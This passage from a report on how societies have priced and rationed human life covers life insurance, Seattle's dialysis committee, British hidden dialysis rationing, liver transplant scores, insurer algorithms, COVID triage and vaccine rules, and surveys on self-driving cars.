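The people who promoted putting a price on life clearly cared how it was framed. Insurers talked about widows, and Schelling talked about risks. But the insurers' new language came with new laws and new kinds of work, so we can't tell from the rise in sales how much the language contributed. Schelling's reframing persuaded economists and officials, but the public never really adopted it. Forty years later, newspapers still took a lower value of a statistical life to mean that lives were worth less.

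A second explanation is that experts settled the matter among themselves. Hood (2017), in *The Science of Value*, asks why a method that made regulation easier to justify prevailed during a period of deregulation. She argues that academic economists gained authority inside the agencies in the 1970s and 1980s and defined the question as theirs. Attempts to bring the same method into courtrooms largely failed. The comparison is useful because both groups considered the same method in roughly the same period. But a court considers a particular person who has died, while an agency considers small risks to a population, so Schelling's distinction could also explain the different outcomes.

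Setting the price of a life out of public view can hide questions of value. The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns* illustrates this with wages. Union members receive much more extra pay for dangerous work than other workers do. Whether the EPA should use the higher figure implied by union wages is a question of values, but it gets decided inside statistical models that few people can read. If this explanation is right, the American public has failed to notice the official price rather than accepted it, and exposure should bring anger, as it did in 2003 and 2008. NICE's threshold is the obvious counterexample because it has survived in public for two decades, though we can't assume that most British patients know what it is.

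Familiarity is the weakest of the three. By the 1890s it was normal for a respectable man to own life insurance, and seeing a neighbour's widow keep her house presumably persuaded people. But Americans who had grown up with insurance still recoiled from the resale of policies, and the EPA's figures still drew objections in 2003, after two decades of official use. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because people can only grow familiar with practices that survive.

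In the American controversies over official figures, people objected to prices that were low, unequal, falling or missing. The tenfold increase of the 1980s seems to have caused no public outcry, though it priced lives just as explicitly. Viscusi's mock jurors, by contrast, punished a carmaker more when it used a higher value, but each juror saw only one figure and had no earlier one to compare it with. Campaigners may also have shaped the pattern, since environmental groups had reason to publicise a cut, and people seem unlikely to protest that the government values their lives too highly.

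This history cannot establish what led people to accept prices on human life. Laws, incomes and experts in the United States all changed along with the way insurers talked, and there is no similar country where only the insurers' language changed. The record is an even weaker guide to reactions to AI. Human officials and companies set all of these prices, and most people encountered them as customers or as statistics. A model's advice on one patient's drug affects an identifiable person, much closer to Schelling's six-year-old girl. Life insurers also had several decades and many salesmen to win people over, while a hospital can install new software in a few months.

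## The record of choosing who gets dialysis, transplants and costly care

From 1960, dialysis machines could keep people with kidney failure alive, but there were far too few of them, so somebody had to decide which patients to treat. One American city gave the choice to a committee, and Congress later paid to treat nearly everyone. British doctors quietly turned patients away. Transplant services and insurers have since used formulas to make some similar decisions.

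### Seattle's committee

In 1960, the physician Belding Scribner and the engineer Wayne Quinton made a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so a dialysis machine could clean the blood week after week. According to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*, the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with room for 12 patients, when 60 needed treatment. Each patient cost about $15,000 a year, so treating all 60 would have cost about $900,000 a year, compared with $180,000 for 12.

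The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so the county medical society appointed seven anonymous volunteers: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first removed anybody medically unsuitable, and advised the committee to reject children and everyone over 45. The committee then excluded people from other states, arguing that Washington's taxpayers had funded the research. These rules improved a remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four. To choose among those left, members considered income, net worth, marital status, number of dependants, education, occupation and "future potential".

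Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla could not afford to move her family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and the labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The committee chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker, who had six. Alexander concluded that a man's chances were best if he had many children, had no money and fell ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

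Choosing between the chemist and the aircraft worker was a tragic trade-off, because it set one life against another. The taboo trade-off, lives against money, was made in setting the budget, which the committee did not control. But the lawyer raised a taboo trade-off when he asked his colleagues what they would do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place. He pointed out that this might benefit everybody, since $900,000 would have treated all 60 patients for a year. The others would not agree, although they were prepared to rank strangers by their jobs and families.

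Some members doubted that they had any right to choose. At their first meeting they seriously discussed drawing straws. The language models asked to allocate a kidney also mostly opted for a random choice. The surgeon on the committee, who had almost voted for a lottery, admitted that he slept better after a committee decision than after deciding one of his own cases.

Proto (2020) reports that the article left many readers aghast, partly because the committee favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. In 1968, the UCLA Law Review complained that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", a reference to the unmarried writer who lived alone by a pond. Committees outside Seattle made similar judgements. *Dialysis for Chronic Renal Failure*, a 1987 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, lists race, sex and "social worth" among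 the criteria that American selection committees used.

### Whether outrage changed the law

In October 1972, Congress extended Medicare to people of any age with kidney failure, covering more than 90% of the population. The scholars Fox and Swazey describe the law as an attempt to resolve the problem of selection, but the timing makes it doubtful that the law was a public reaction to the Seattle committee. The article had appeared ten years earlier, and the committee had dissolved in 1967, when home dialysis freed enough beds to make it unnecessary.

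Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, gives a less dramatic explanation. The number of Americans on dialysis grew from under 1,000 in about 1967 to roughly 10,000 in 1972. Patients and doctors wrote to their representatives, and the National Kidney Foundation hired a lobbyist. Congress was already extending Medicare to disabled people, so a senator could add kidney patients by deeming them disabled. Many politicians also expected national health insurance to follow soon, which made helping one group first seem less unfair. The Senate debated the amendment for about half an hour on a Saturday morning and passed it by 52 votes to 3.

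Rettig also rejects a popular story about Shep Glazer, who underwent dialysis in front of a House committee in 1971. The doctor stopped the machine after perhaps five minutes because Glazer's heart had developed a dangerous rhythm. The press loved the demonstration, but a congressional aide recalled that the parent of a child with haemophilia had impressed the committee far more.

Still, Rettig thinks that widespread publicity about people dying for lack of treatment, including stories about identified patients, was probably necessary. Alexander's article was an early and famous example. It is therefore reasonable to think the outrage helped make the shortage a national issue, but did not produce the law by itself. Senator Russell Long, whose support was crucial, remembered a simpler political motive: "Often you would rather vote for something than explain why you voted against it."

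Paying for everyone's dialysis shifted the trade-off from one among kidney patients to one between them and people with other illnesses. One Senate aide had asked why kidney patients should come before people with cancer, and Rettig concedes that the law does appear, in retrospect, to have treated others unfairly. The public forecast was that the programme would cost $250 million a year after four years. By the mid-1980s it cost nearly $2 billion a year, and less than 0.2% of Medicare's patients accounted for over 5% of its budget. *In the Literature* (2004) mentions an estimate that up to 20% of dialysis patients might be poor candidates for the treatment, but says that memories of the committees had left kidney doctors unwilling to consider rationing at all.

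### Britain's clinical judgment

Britain had the same dialysis machines but less money. In *The Painful Prescription* (1984), the American economist Henry Aaron and physician William Schwartz reported that British doctors told older patients, or led them to believe, that dialysis was unsuitable for them. The doctors gave a medical reason for a decision that was partly about money, a clear example of what Calabresi and Bobbitt called a subterfuge.

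Halper (1985) describes the arrangement in *Life and Death in a Welfare State*. In the 1960s, the health ministry decided on a small dialysis programme and got eminent physicians to approve it. These physicians cared more about the quality of the first units than about how many patients they would treat. Regional officials later worked within fixed budgets and expanded the service slowly. General practitioners and hospital doctors then did most of the refusing, since they could choose not to refer a patient to a kidney specialist. Patients could not see a specialist without a referral, and most accepted what their doctor said. When patients complained, the doctors sometimes changed their minds.

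In 1982, Britain began treating 29.5 new patients per million people, while the rates in France, West Germany and Italry ranged from 37.9 to 47.3. To match those rates, Britain, with a population of about 56 million, would have had to treat roughly 470 to 1,000 more new patients a year. Nearly all the people who went untreated were over 45 or had another illness, such as diabetes.

Doctors disagreed widely about who was suitable, though they called these decisions clinical judgment. In one study that Halper describes, 25 British kidney specialists each had to reject 10 of 40 imaginary patients. All 25 agreed on only 13 patients, all of whom they accepted. Six of the patients they rejected most often were based on real people whose treatment had succeeded. The specialist A. J. Wing told *The Times* that "Some of us have to tell lies to older patients", for example that their hearts were too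 weak for dialysis. He said the lies were meant to make both patients and doctors more comfortable.

Not every refusal was a conscious lie. Some general practitioners were following rules that specialists had long abandoned, and many doctors thought it right to treat several cheaper patients instead of one expensive one. Others worked against the limits. When a simpler form of dialysis arrived in the early 1980s and overran hospital budgets, hospitals asked general practitioners to put the bags of fluid on ordinary prescriptions. UK Kidney History's *Starting and stopping dialysis* calls this a subterfuge too, and says that attempts to stop it failed. It adds that the rationing became a scandal in the press and on television.

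Americans were arguing about Seattle's committee within about a year of its first meeting, while Britain's hidden rationing lasted about two decades. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference, but British patients may also have been more deferential, and they had fewer ways to find another doctor.

### Should rationing be open?

In 1997, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published opposing articles on whether the health service should ration openly. The ethicist Len Doyal argued that it should. OHE's *Our Certain Fate* summarises his view that explicit criteria are essential for "the moral management of health care". The dialysis record supports him on one point, because when patients are told only that their hearts are too weak, neither they nor other voters have reason to question the budget or vote to change it. Halper observes that in the 1960s Americans debated who should get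 dialysis, while British leaders never addressed the question publicly.

The economist Joanna Coast argued against explicit rules, partly because she thought openness itself causes suffering. Citizens who help set the rules may be distressed at having denied somebody care. Patients may also suffer more if they know that a treatment exists and that others have decided not to pay for it than if they believe nothing can be done. The sociologist David Mechanic had made a practical argument in the same journal in 1995. He thought that explicit rules would concentrate public anger and prove politically unstable, and that doctors could adapt to individual patients better than such rules could.

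Coast's argument depends on the secret being kept. A patient who discovers the lie learns both that the money was missing and that her doctor deceived her, and she may doubt what he tells her next. Mechanic's argument is harder to answer, because rigid rules miss things that a good doctor would notice. But the specialists disagreed about 27 of 40 patients, which shows that when doctors have flexibility, a patient's life can depend on which doctor he sees.

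People can support open rationing and still distrust those who carry it out. All the participants in *Rationing cancer treatment*, a 2018 Norwegian interview study, supported setting priorities by explicit criteria, but they distrusted the central process that applied those criteria and worried about the patient in front of them.

### A score for livers

With a transplant score, the rule for choosing patients is explicit and a computer does the calculation. Britain has used one for livers since March 2018. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three obvious goals the health service could have chosen. Doctors could give each liver to the sickest patient, the one likely to live longest afterwards, or the one whose life it would extend the most. The health service chose the third after simulations suggested that it would reduce deaths on the waiting list and save the most years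 of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*.

The Transplant Benefit Score measures this gain by predicting how many days a patient would live over the next five years with the donated liver, then subtracting the predicted days without it. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the prediction uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first. This is a tragic trade-off because giving a liver to one patient means withholding it from another, and the formula does not include price.

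When researchers calculated the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using typical values for missing data, older patients scored much higher. The table shows medians, in days, so the difference between the first two rows does not exactly equal the third.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
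| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

One reason is the five-year limit. Five years is about 1,826 days, so a patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant can score at most 965, even if a new liver would give her another 40 years. She can't match a typical older patient's score until she becomes much sicker.

But the limit does not explain why the model predicts that younger patients will survive so much longer without a transplant, and that prediction accounts for nearly all of the gap. The two groups were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease, though older people may die sooner at the same level of illness. The researchers also warned that limited follow-up and biased waiting-list data could have distorted the predictions.

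Counting more years would remove much of the case for putting a 65-year-old first but would not clearly put a 35-year-old ahead, judging by the estimates in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026). The paper estimates the gain from a transplant at 6.43 years for people aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. These estimates also stop at a fixed horizon, so they leave out some of the years that the youngest patients could gain.

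The problem became public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on younger patients whom the score disadvantaged. By then the formula had been in use for more than five years. Nobody had written a rule favouring older patients, so reading the scheme's stated aims would not have revealed the problem. The formula's defenders can point out that death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after 2018, which suggests that the previous system had failed older patients.

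NHS officials had updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. They later opened a wider review and asked patients which of the three goals they preferred. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that the scheme was still running in October 2025. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Doctors still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which made up about a quarter of transplants from dead donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

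Before the United States changed its lung allocation rules in March 2023, the national transplant network asked patients, donor families, doctors and others to compare the goals of allocation in pairs and say which mattered more. Its committee used the answers in designing a 100-point score. Urgency and expected survival after a transplant count for up to 25 points each, being under 18 brings 20, and the rest depend on factors such as blood type, height and distance. Anyone who objects to the preference for children can see how large it is, whereas the British preference for older patients emerged from thousands of predictions.

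Weights that are stated openly can still be contentious. The current American liver transplant score gives women 1.33 extra points. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (2024) objects that this adjustment lacks a biological justification and conflicts with the aim of a purely objective score.

### Insurers' algorithms

The financial motive is much more obvious when an insurer uses software to limit care, because the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued that July. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for treatments patients had already received.

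A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used software to cut off payment for care that patients still needed. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older person will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors, although patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the software only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules.

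The complaint treats the 90% figure as an error rate, but it also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 people were refused and 200 appealed, 180 would win, which reveals little about the other 99,800. People with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. A Senate subcommittee provided better evidence of a change in October 2024, when it found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing such care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though a higher rate does not prove that software caused the rise or that the refusals were wrong.

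In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The remaining claims therefore depend on whether it let software make those decisions instead, and the court does not have to decide whether an insurer may weigh health against money.

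Medicare itself has adopted a similar approach. Under a trial planned to run in six states from January 2026, technology companies review requests for certain treatments and earn a share of the spending they prevent, though a clinician must confirm each refusal. Under Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game model, people have most reason to distrust this kind of weighing, because whoever does it profits from letting the patient down.

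### Weighing, bias and error

We can better tell what people object to in these cases by imagining the same choice made fairly and accurately and asking who would still be angry. A lottery in Seattle would have satisfied the critic who worried about Thoreau, but not those who thought no one should play God or those who thought the country could afford more machines. The 1972 law addressed all three complaints, so we can't tell from its popularity which of them mattered most.

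In Britain, the public could not object to doctors weighing lives against costs while the doctors were hiding it. When the scandal broke, people were reacting to a shortage, a preference for the young and a series of lies, and the record does not show how much each contributed to the reaction.

Critics of the formula for allocating livers have mostly asked for better predictions, a longer time limit or a different goal, all of which would still leave a formula ranking patients. Few seem to want a committee to decide again. This fits the theory that people will tolerate careful weighing of one life against another, but patients on a waiting list may also accept ranking because they know there aren't enough livers for everyone.

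The insurance cases involve taboo trade-offs, but the lawsuits are mainly about mistakes, haste and broken promises. Lawyers have good reason to frame them this way, since a patient can win by showing that an insurer broke its contract but not by showing that it considered the cost, so their filings are a poor guide to what angers the public. A fairer test of what angers the public would be an insurer that openly refused a treatment because of its price, using accurate predictions and a rule its customers had read. NICE comes closest to this, and patients still protest when it turns down a drug they need.

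## The record of triage and vaccine rules in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals in several countries expected to run short of ventilators. Many American states had published rules for choosing whom to treat. These rules dealt with tragic trade-offs, because giving one patient a ventilator meant denying it to another. Governments also faced a choice closer to a taboo trade-off when they decided how much economic damage to accept to prevent deaths.

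### How a ventilator protocol worked

Most protocols started with a score for short-term survival, usually the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as a patient's organs fail. Some then excluded people with certain conditions or added points for other illnesses. A tie-breaker, such as age or a lottery, separated patients who ranked equally. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found detailed public guidelines in 26 states. Fifteen used SOFA, 11 excluded some patients outright, and six broke ties in favour of younger patients.

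The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) aimed to save the most lives. They excluded only patients who would die almost immediately even with treatment, and they rejected old age as a criterion because it discriminates against the elderly. Hospitals were to break ties by lottery, but could put a child ahead of an adult. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), a model policy for hospitals, aimed to save the most years of life as well as the most lives. It added two points to a patient's score for a major illness and four for one likely to kill the patient within a year. Patients with the lowest totals had priority, and ties went to the younger patient.

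Suppose three people need a ventilator. The score bands in the New York column come from *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024).

| Patient | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, 70, SOFA 5, moderately severe lung disease | Highest priority (SOFA 7 or less) | 1 + 2 = 3 points |
| David, 45, SOFA 8, no other illness | Middle priority (SOFA 8–11) | 2 points |
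| Ruth, 30, SOFA 10, no other illness | Middle priority (SOFA 8–11) | 3 points |

If there is only one ventilator, Maria gets it under New York's rules and David gets it under Pittsburgh's. If there are two, New York's rules give one to Maria and assign the other by lot between David and Ruth. Pittsburgh's rules give one to David and the other to Ruth, because she is younger than Maria. Maria comes last under Pittsburgh's rules because of the two points for her lung disease. Without them, she would have one point and come first under both protocols.

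Similar differences would have affected real patients. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two sets of rules to past intensive-care admissions. One set placed 4.3% of patients in the lowest priority group and the other placed 8.9%, and the two groups contained substantially different patients.

Both protocols took the decision away from the patient's own doctor and gave it to a triage officer or team. In New York, this officer would see the patient's data but never the patient. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a family could appeal an initial refusal only by arguing that the team had miscalculated the score. The officers were therefore meant to work much as software would, applying a fixed rule to a set of numbers.

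### Italy's age limit

Doctors in northern Italy faced the shortage before most American hospitals did. On 6 March 2020, SIAARTI, the society of Italy's anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, issued recommendations for choosing among patients. According to *The Italian document*, a paper on intensive-care decisions in the pandemic, the society advised doctors to favour the patients most likely to survive, and then those with the most years of life to gain. It also told them to consider age, other illnesses and how well the patient had functioned before. The most contentious statement, quoted in *When Outcomes Diverge*, was that an age limit for intensive care "may ultimately need to be set".

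Piazza (2020), in *Saving Limited Resources During Covid-19 Pandemic*, thought that anyone who heard about choosing patients by age out of context would reject the idea as inhuman. But Piazza pointed out that intensive-care doctors had faced such choices before the pandemic, often alone. This fits Fiske and Tetlock's view that people object to a trade-off when somebody makes it explicit, although Piazza was giving an opinion and had not measured how Italians reacted.

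Italy's government reduced the need for an age limit by paying for more intensive-care beds. The country had 5,179 at the start of the pandemic and 8,765 by December 2020. More money can't always fix a shortage so quickly. New York's task force warned that even if the state bought enough ventilators for a severe pandemic, it would not have enough trained staff to run them.

### The disability complaints

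American disability organisations filed complaints against nearly a dozen states, according to Disability Scoop's *States Pressured To Remove Disability Bias From Medical Care Guidelines* (2020). The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) resolved the complaint against Alabama first. It concerned 2010 criteria that allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some state websites. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the state agreed to take them down, announce that they were not in effect, and keep similar provisions and age cut-offs out of future guidelines.

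Other states rewrote rules that were still current. Pennsylvania had listed particular impairments that lowered a patient's priority. It replaced them with individual assessments based on medical evidence, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). Tennessee went further, as HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) describes. It dropped its list of excluded conditions, told doctors to consider only the risk of imminent death instead of long-term life expectancy, and protected disabled patients from losing ventilators they had brought from home. HHS closed all three cases without finding any state liable.

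The revised plans still ranked patients, and the head of the civil rights office encouraged states to adopt clear triage policies. The complaints were about counting a disability or a diagnosis against a patient, much like the objections to the senior death discount and to QALYs. But a complaint to a civil rights office has to allege discrimination, so this record would leave out people who disliked triage for other reasons.

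Pittsburgh also changed its policy. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) contains no list of illnesses and adds points for other illness only if doctors expect the patient to die within a year, so Maria's lung disease would probably no longer count against her. It subtracts a point for essential workers and a point for people from very disadvantaged neighbourhoods. It also recommends a different survival score, citing evidence that SOFA was miscalibrated in ways that would unfairly disadvantage Black patients. It states that a patient expected to live 3 more years now ranks equally with one expected to live 30.

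Triage protocols that ignore age and life expectancy can lead to more deaths. Herington and colleagues simulated several protocols using the records of 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, assuming one ventilator for every two patients.

| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| No shortage | 726 |
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 392 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 389 |
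| SOFA alone | 380 |
| New York | 376 |
| Maryland (SOFA and severe illness) | 371 |
| Lottery | 363 |

Giving ventilators to the youngest patients first saved 16 more people per 1,000 than New York's rule. It also gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients and 65% of Hispanic patients but only 47% of white patients, who were older on average. A rule that protects one group from discrimination can therefore leave another worse off. But the choice of rule mattered much less than the shortage, which caused 363 deaths per 1,000 under a lottery. The best rule prevented only 29 of those deaths. The simulation assumed that everyone without a ventilator would die, and it left out the periodic reassessments that most protocols require.

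### Stanford's vaccine formula

On 18 December 2020, about a hundred Stanford Medicine doctors protested at a photo opportunity planned for the California institution's first COVID-19 vaccinations. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reports that only seven of about 5,000 doses had gone to residents and fellows, the doctors in training. Stanford had about 1,300 of them, many of whom worked closely with COVID patients. The allocation included some senior doctors who were working from home.

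Stanford had ranked its staff with a formula that awarded points for signs of risk. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) describes an email in which residents explained their low scores. The formula gave points for work location, but residents received none because they were not assigned to a particular unit. It also gave more points to older people, and residents are mostly young. A 60-year-old who saw patients by video could therefore outrank a 29-year-old who put breathing tubes into people with COVID.

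BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a manager told the protesters, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work". The residents did not accept this excuse. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), they wrote that they understood the error had come to light on Tuesday and that somebody had decided not to correct the plan before releasing it. Stanford's leaders apologised, dropped the formula and gave more doses to residents and fellows. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that UCSF, a nearby medical centre, had instead put the staff with the most patient contact first, including janitors.

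The formula, which news reports called an algorithm, was a simple points system, not an AI model. People had chosen its inputs, and anyone with the list could have counted the residents on it. It also produced no written reasoning, so the protest is weak evidence of how people would react to a model that visibly weighs lives.

The Stanford case is more useful as evidence about blame. Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory suggests that a hospital might use software to avoid responsibility for hard choices. This failed almost at once at Stanford, but the people affected were doctors who knew how the hospital worked and could protest at its entrance. Patients might find it harder to tell whether managers had known about an error.

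The residents also objected to secrecy. One of them, Angela Primbas, complained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* that residents had not known how administrators were allocating the vaccine. There is little sign that they minded the use of points itself. A formula that counted their contact with patients would have addressed their main complaint.

### Deaths against jobs

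Lockdowns prevented deaths but reduced employment, schooling and income. *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies* reports experiments in which people voted on whether to lift COVID restrictions. The share voting to lift them was 12.9% when the description mentioned only that infections would rise, 14.9% when it gave death rates for groups at risk, and 25.4% when it set the rise in infections against higher unemployment.

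About three-quarters of participants still wanted to keep the restrictions, but mentioning the economy did not make people more protective of health. They may have thought of unemployment as harm to families rather than lost money, which would make the choice look more tragic than taboo. The description that mentioned unemployment also referred to infections instead of deaths, so it did not directly test lives against jobs.

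*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) came closer to such a test. It asked Dutch adults to choose between ways of relaxing the lockdown, described only by their effects on health, the economy, education, personal income and other matters. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much lasting harm to education, for example, the average person would accept to prevent one death. The choices implied a price for a life, though participants may never have consciously set one.

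*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports a survey in which 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries judged several dilemmas, including the tragic choice of whether to put younger patients before older ones. Their answers varied along two dimensions, one concerned with human life expectancy and the other with the health of all sentient beings. This pattern was stronger among people who favoured utilitarian choices on a standard test.

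In *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, 1,461 people had to choose between two imaginary patients who both needed intensive care. The researchers forced a choice so that participants could not express a belief in treating everyone equally, which makes it easier to measure which traits people favour. But the results can't show how many people would rather draw lots, or how many would object to a hospital ranking patients at all.

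The clearest public anger in this record was over tragic trade-offs, while survey participants made choices close to taboo trade-offs without apparent difficulty. This seems to contradict the sacred-value-protection model, but the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare because the protesters and complainants were judging institutions that had ranked them or people they represented, while the survey participants were making their own choices. Neither lockdown study asked participants to judge a leader who had weighed deaths against the economy.

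The emergency also makes the evidence hard to interpret. *Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared answers to moral dilemmas from 2014 and 2020. In 2020, older adults were less willing to violate one person's rights for the greater good, by an average of 0.72 out of 8 responses. The pandemic may have caused this, but politics and culture had also changed in those six years, and only the 2014 participants had received a gift card. Another team used a similar online test and reported the opposite result.

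Many people were also reacting to rules that hospitals never put into effect. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large New York City health system that came close to rationing ventilators in spring 2020 but never formally did so. Advocates who read a triage plan may respond differently from a family whose relative has just lost a ventilator because of it.

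## Surveys, company statements and rules on whom a self-driving car should spare

Engineers program a self-driving car long before it encounters the people it might hit, just as American states wrote their ventilator rules before anyone knew which patients would need a ventilator. If the car can't avoid killing somebody, choosing whom to spare is a tragic trade-off. Programming the car also involves taboo trade-offs, such as accepting a slightly higher risk to a cyclist to save time, but the best-known surveys are about tragic ones.

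### Approving of one car and buying another

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans in six online studies. According to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper, 76% of participants in the first study thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second study, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

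People felt differently about their own cars. In the third study, participants rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers over pedestrians, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people.

Buyers face a social dilemma because each is tempted by a car that protects its own passengers, even if everybody would be safer with cars that minimized deaths. A law could require such cars, but participants on average opposed one and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car. If self-driving cars crash much less often than human drivers, the law could increase deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars.

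Participants answered before anyone could buy a fully self-driving car, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would buy. Buyers may never ask about a crash that their car will almost certainly not have, unless they read about it in a survey or news story.

### The Moral Machine and the missing answer

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used an online game to ask whom a self-driving car should spare. In each scene, the car could not avoid killing somebody, and players chose between two outcomes. In one scene, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The scenes varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of people on each side. Players in 233 countries and territories made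 39.61 million decisions.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so players choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The players were not typical of the world's population. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that among the half a million who gave details about themselves, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18.

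Players of the game could not answer that a person's age or sex should not matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program the cars. Some had to choose between two groups, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

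A forced choice shows which way people lean but not whether they think that preference should count. A man who considers sex irrelevant must still choose between sparing a man and sparing a woman. If a faint sense of chivalry decides it, his answer looks the same as the answer of someone who firmly believes cars should put women first. When nearly everyone leans slightly the same way, the result looks like a strong preference. Tests that force language models to choose between lives can mislead in a similar way.

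Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued in *Reply to* that the wording had made equality more attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that the third option could just as accurately say the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study. Equality remained popular, at 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for status, but support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

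The Moral Machine also let players set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 players who used the sliders still strongly favoured the young, larger groups and people crossing legally. The most common setting for sex, fitness and status was equality, although in the game players had favoured people of high status. The sliders started at positions based on each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final settings.

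Both methods therefore suggest that most people don't want cars to rank lives by sex, fitness or status, but their results differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Counting lives was much less controversial. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered how many people were at risk but not their personal features over one that considered both. Critics of the senior death discount and of pandemic triage rules also objected mainly to ranking people.

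### Mercedes-Benz and the people in the car

Carmakers had mostly avoided saying whom their cars would save. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 5 October 2016) reported an interview with Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver-assistance and safety systems. Von Hugo said that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car." He reasoned that sacrificing the car could save other people, but in a complicated crash nobody knows what will happen to them next. He added that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

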